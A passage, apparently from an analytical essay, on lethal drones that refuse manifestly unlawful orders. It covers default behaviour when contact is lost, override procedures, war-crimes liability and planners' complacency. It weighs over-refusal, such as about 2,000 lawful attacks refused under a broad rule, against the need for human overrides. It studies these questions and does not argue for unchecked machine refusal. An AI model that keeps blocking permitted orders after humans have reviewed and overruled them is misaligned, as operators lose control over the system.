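| Strike a hospital when the log contains no warning and no troops are under fire | Active refusal until somebody gives a warning and it expires unheeded | Hold fire |
| Bomb an apartment block; 15 civilians are expected to die | Passive refusal and referral to a legal adviser | Follow the default that the commander chose before launch |

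The last default should depend on how much harm waiting could do. A drone sent to kill a sleeping brigade commander can circle or come home, but it may have to act at once if its target is about to fire a missile at a city. In either case, the drone's own commander should have to choose the default before launch and record his reasons.

Losing contact should never give the drone more authority. If silence counted as permission, a commander who expected a lawyer to say no could switch off the radio. But if the drone waits by default, an enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link. Wei and Shu accept that a system that always stops when a component fails may be safer, but call it strategically brittle. For manifestly unlawful orders, that brittleness does little harm, since the army has no legitimate need to carry them out.

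### Who can override a refusal

Patzig could have overridden any rule that he alone controlled. But a rule that nobody could override might leave engineers in a minefield because the software mistook a gunner for a civilian. Grimal and Pollard expect commanders eventually to "respect" a machine's decision not to follow an order, but they are describing future machines whose decision-making is good enough to make them appear conscious. Current models that mark ambulances as targets are not reliable enough for commanders to defer to them in this way.

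In the previous section's illustrative example, the narrow rule correctly refused 40 of 100,000 orders and wrongly refused about 10. Suppose commanders appeal against every refusal and an independent reviewer judges 90 per cent of both kinds correctly. The reviewer would release about nine of the lawful attacks, but also four of the unlawful ones. If the order-givers could override refusals without review, all 40 unlawful attacks could go ahead.

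Under the broad rule, the same reviewer would release about 1,800 of the 2,000 refused lawful attacks and eight or nine of the 85 refused unlawful ones. That would leave about 200 false refusals and about 76 unlawful orders stopped. The broad rule therefore needs a staffed override far more than the narrow rule does.

**A second officer** can answer quickly and may understand the battle. But if he serves under the officer who gave the order, he may be afraid to disagree, and if he has read the same faulty intelligence, he will repeat the mistake. American nuclear missile crews need two officers to launch, but the two check that the order is genuine, and a genuine order can still be unlawful. A second officer should come from outside the command of the officer who gave the order, and should look at the evidence before hearing that officer's explanation.

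**A lawyer** is better able to notice a missing warning, but may be no better at telling a surrendering soldier from an ambush. A lawyer's approval can also protect the people who carry out a crime. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, passed after the torture memoranda, made good-faith reliance on legal advice an important factor in deciding whether a person of ordinary understanding would have known that an interrogation practice was unlawful. Soldiers who overrode a machine's refusal on a compliant lawyer's advice could make a similar argument.

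**A logged override** lets the commander proceed alone but records his name and reasons. It suits the apartment block case, because the law already leaves that judgement to him. It is much too weak for an order to kill prisoners, because a log deters only someone who expects an investigation and would be read only after the prisoners were dead.

If the machine refuses an order as manifestly unlawful, the state could require both an outside officer and a lawyer to approve any override, and allow them to do so only if they identify a mistake in the refusal, such as that a vehicle marked with a red cross is carrying ammunition. Citing "military necessity" would not be enough, because it does not identify such a mistake. Anthropic's reported offer to take calls about exceptions would be a poor substitute for this review. Its staff might not have the evidence or security clearance to judge an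 attack in the minutes available, and they have no authority over the operation.

Stopping an attack should be easier. Any operator who sees children beside the truck should be able to stop the drone without a second signature, because a delay, unlike a death, can usually be undone.

Overriding a machine's refusal mainly affects the evidence in a later trial. The refusal is not a legal ruling, so overriding a mistaken one does not make a lawful attack criminal. But if the screen showed that the targets were prisoners, the commander could hardly claim that he did not know. Disproportionate attacks are harder to prosecute. The Rome Statute requires knowledge that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and a logged estimate of forty deaths proves only that he knew how many people were expected to die.

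The second officer takes a risk too, because a court may convict him of assisting a crime if he knowingly approves it, although the Rome Statute also requires that he acted for the purpose of helping. Under the Al Hassan ruling, he could not plead superior orders if he only assisted. The soldier who fires might still have the superior orders defence for a war crime, but a refusal notice that explains why the order is unlawful would weaken it.

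The log also affects the liability of generals who never saw the order. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of his troops' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A general who receives a monthly list of overrides of the machine's refusal to attack surrendering soldiers, and does nothing, could hardly claim he didn't know. This gives an army that wants to protect its generals a reason not to send them the list.

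### When the machine does not refuse

A system with a narrow rule does not test whether the strike on the apartment block is proportionate, so if it raises no objection, that is no evidence that 15 deaths are acceptable. The planner who submitted the strike may still conclude from the lack of an objection that the strike is lawful.

Even across all orders, the lack of a refusal is weak evidence that an order is lawful. In the illustrative example, 100 of 100,000 orders are unlawful, or one in 1,000. The narrow rule lets 60 of them through, so about one in 1,700 of the orders it allows is unlawful. The broad rule lets 15 through, or about one in 6,500. That lower rate is more reassuring, but it would also give planners more reason to stop checking.

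The harm depends on how much people's own checks weaken. Suppose people working without the machine would catch 50 of 100 unlawful orders. If the machine stops 40 and people still catch half of the remaining 60, the total rises to 70. But if people relax and catch fewer than 10 of those 60, more unlawful orders will be carried out than without the machine.

A defendant could also argue that he reasonably took the machine's silence as confirmation that the order was lawful. Courts decide whether an order was manifestly unlawful in the circumstances, which may include the army having described the machine as refusing such orders. The argument is plausible for a gunner who knew only the coordinates, but it should fail for someone who could see the prisoners' raised hands, because he had better evidence than the machine's silence.

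Designers can make the misunderstanding less likely. The screen should never show a green light or the word "cleared". It could list what the system did not assess, such as "proportionality: not tested". Designers could also require planners to enter their own legal assessment before seeing the machine's result, though planners may learn to enter stock phrases.

A better check is to include invented unlawful orders in exercises, choosing ones the software is known to miss. If planners approve more of these orders after the software is introduced than they did before, they are treating the lack of a warning as clearance. The army would then need to restore the human checks before relying on the software.
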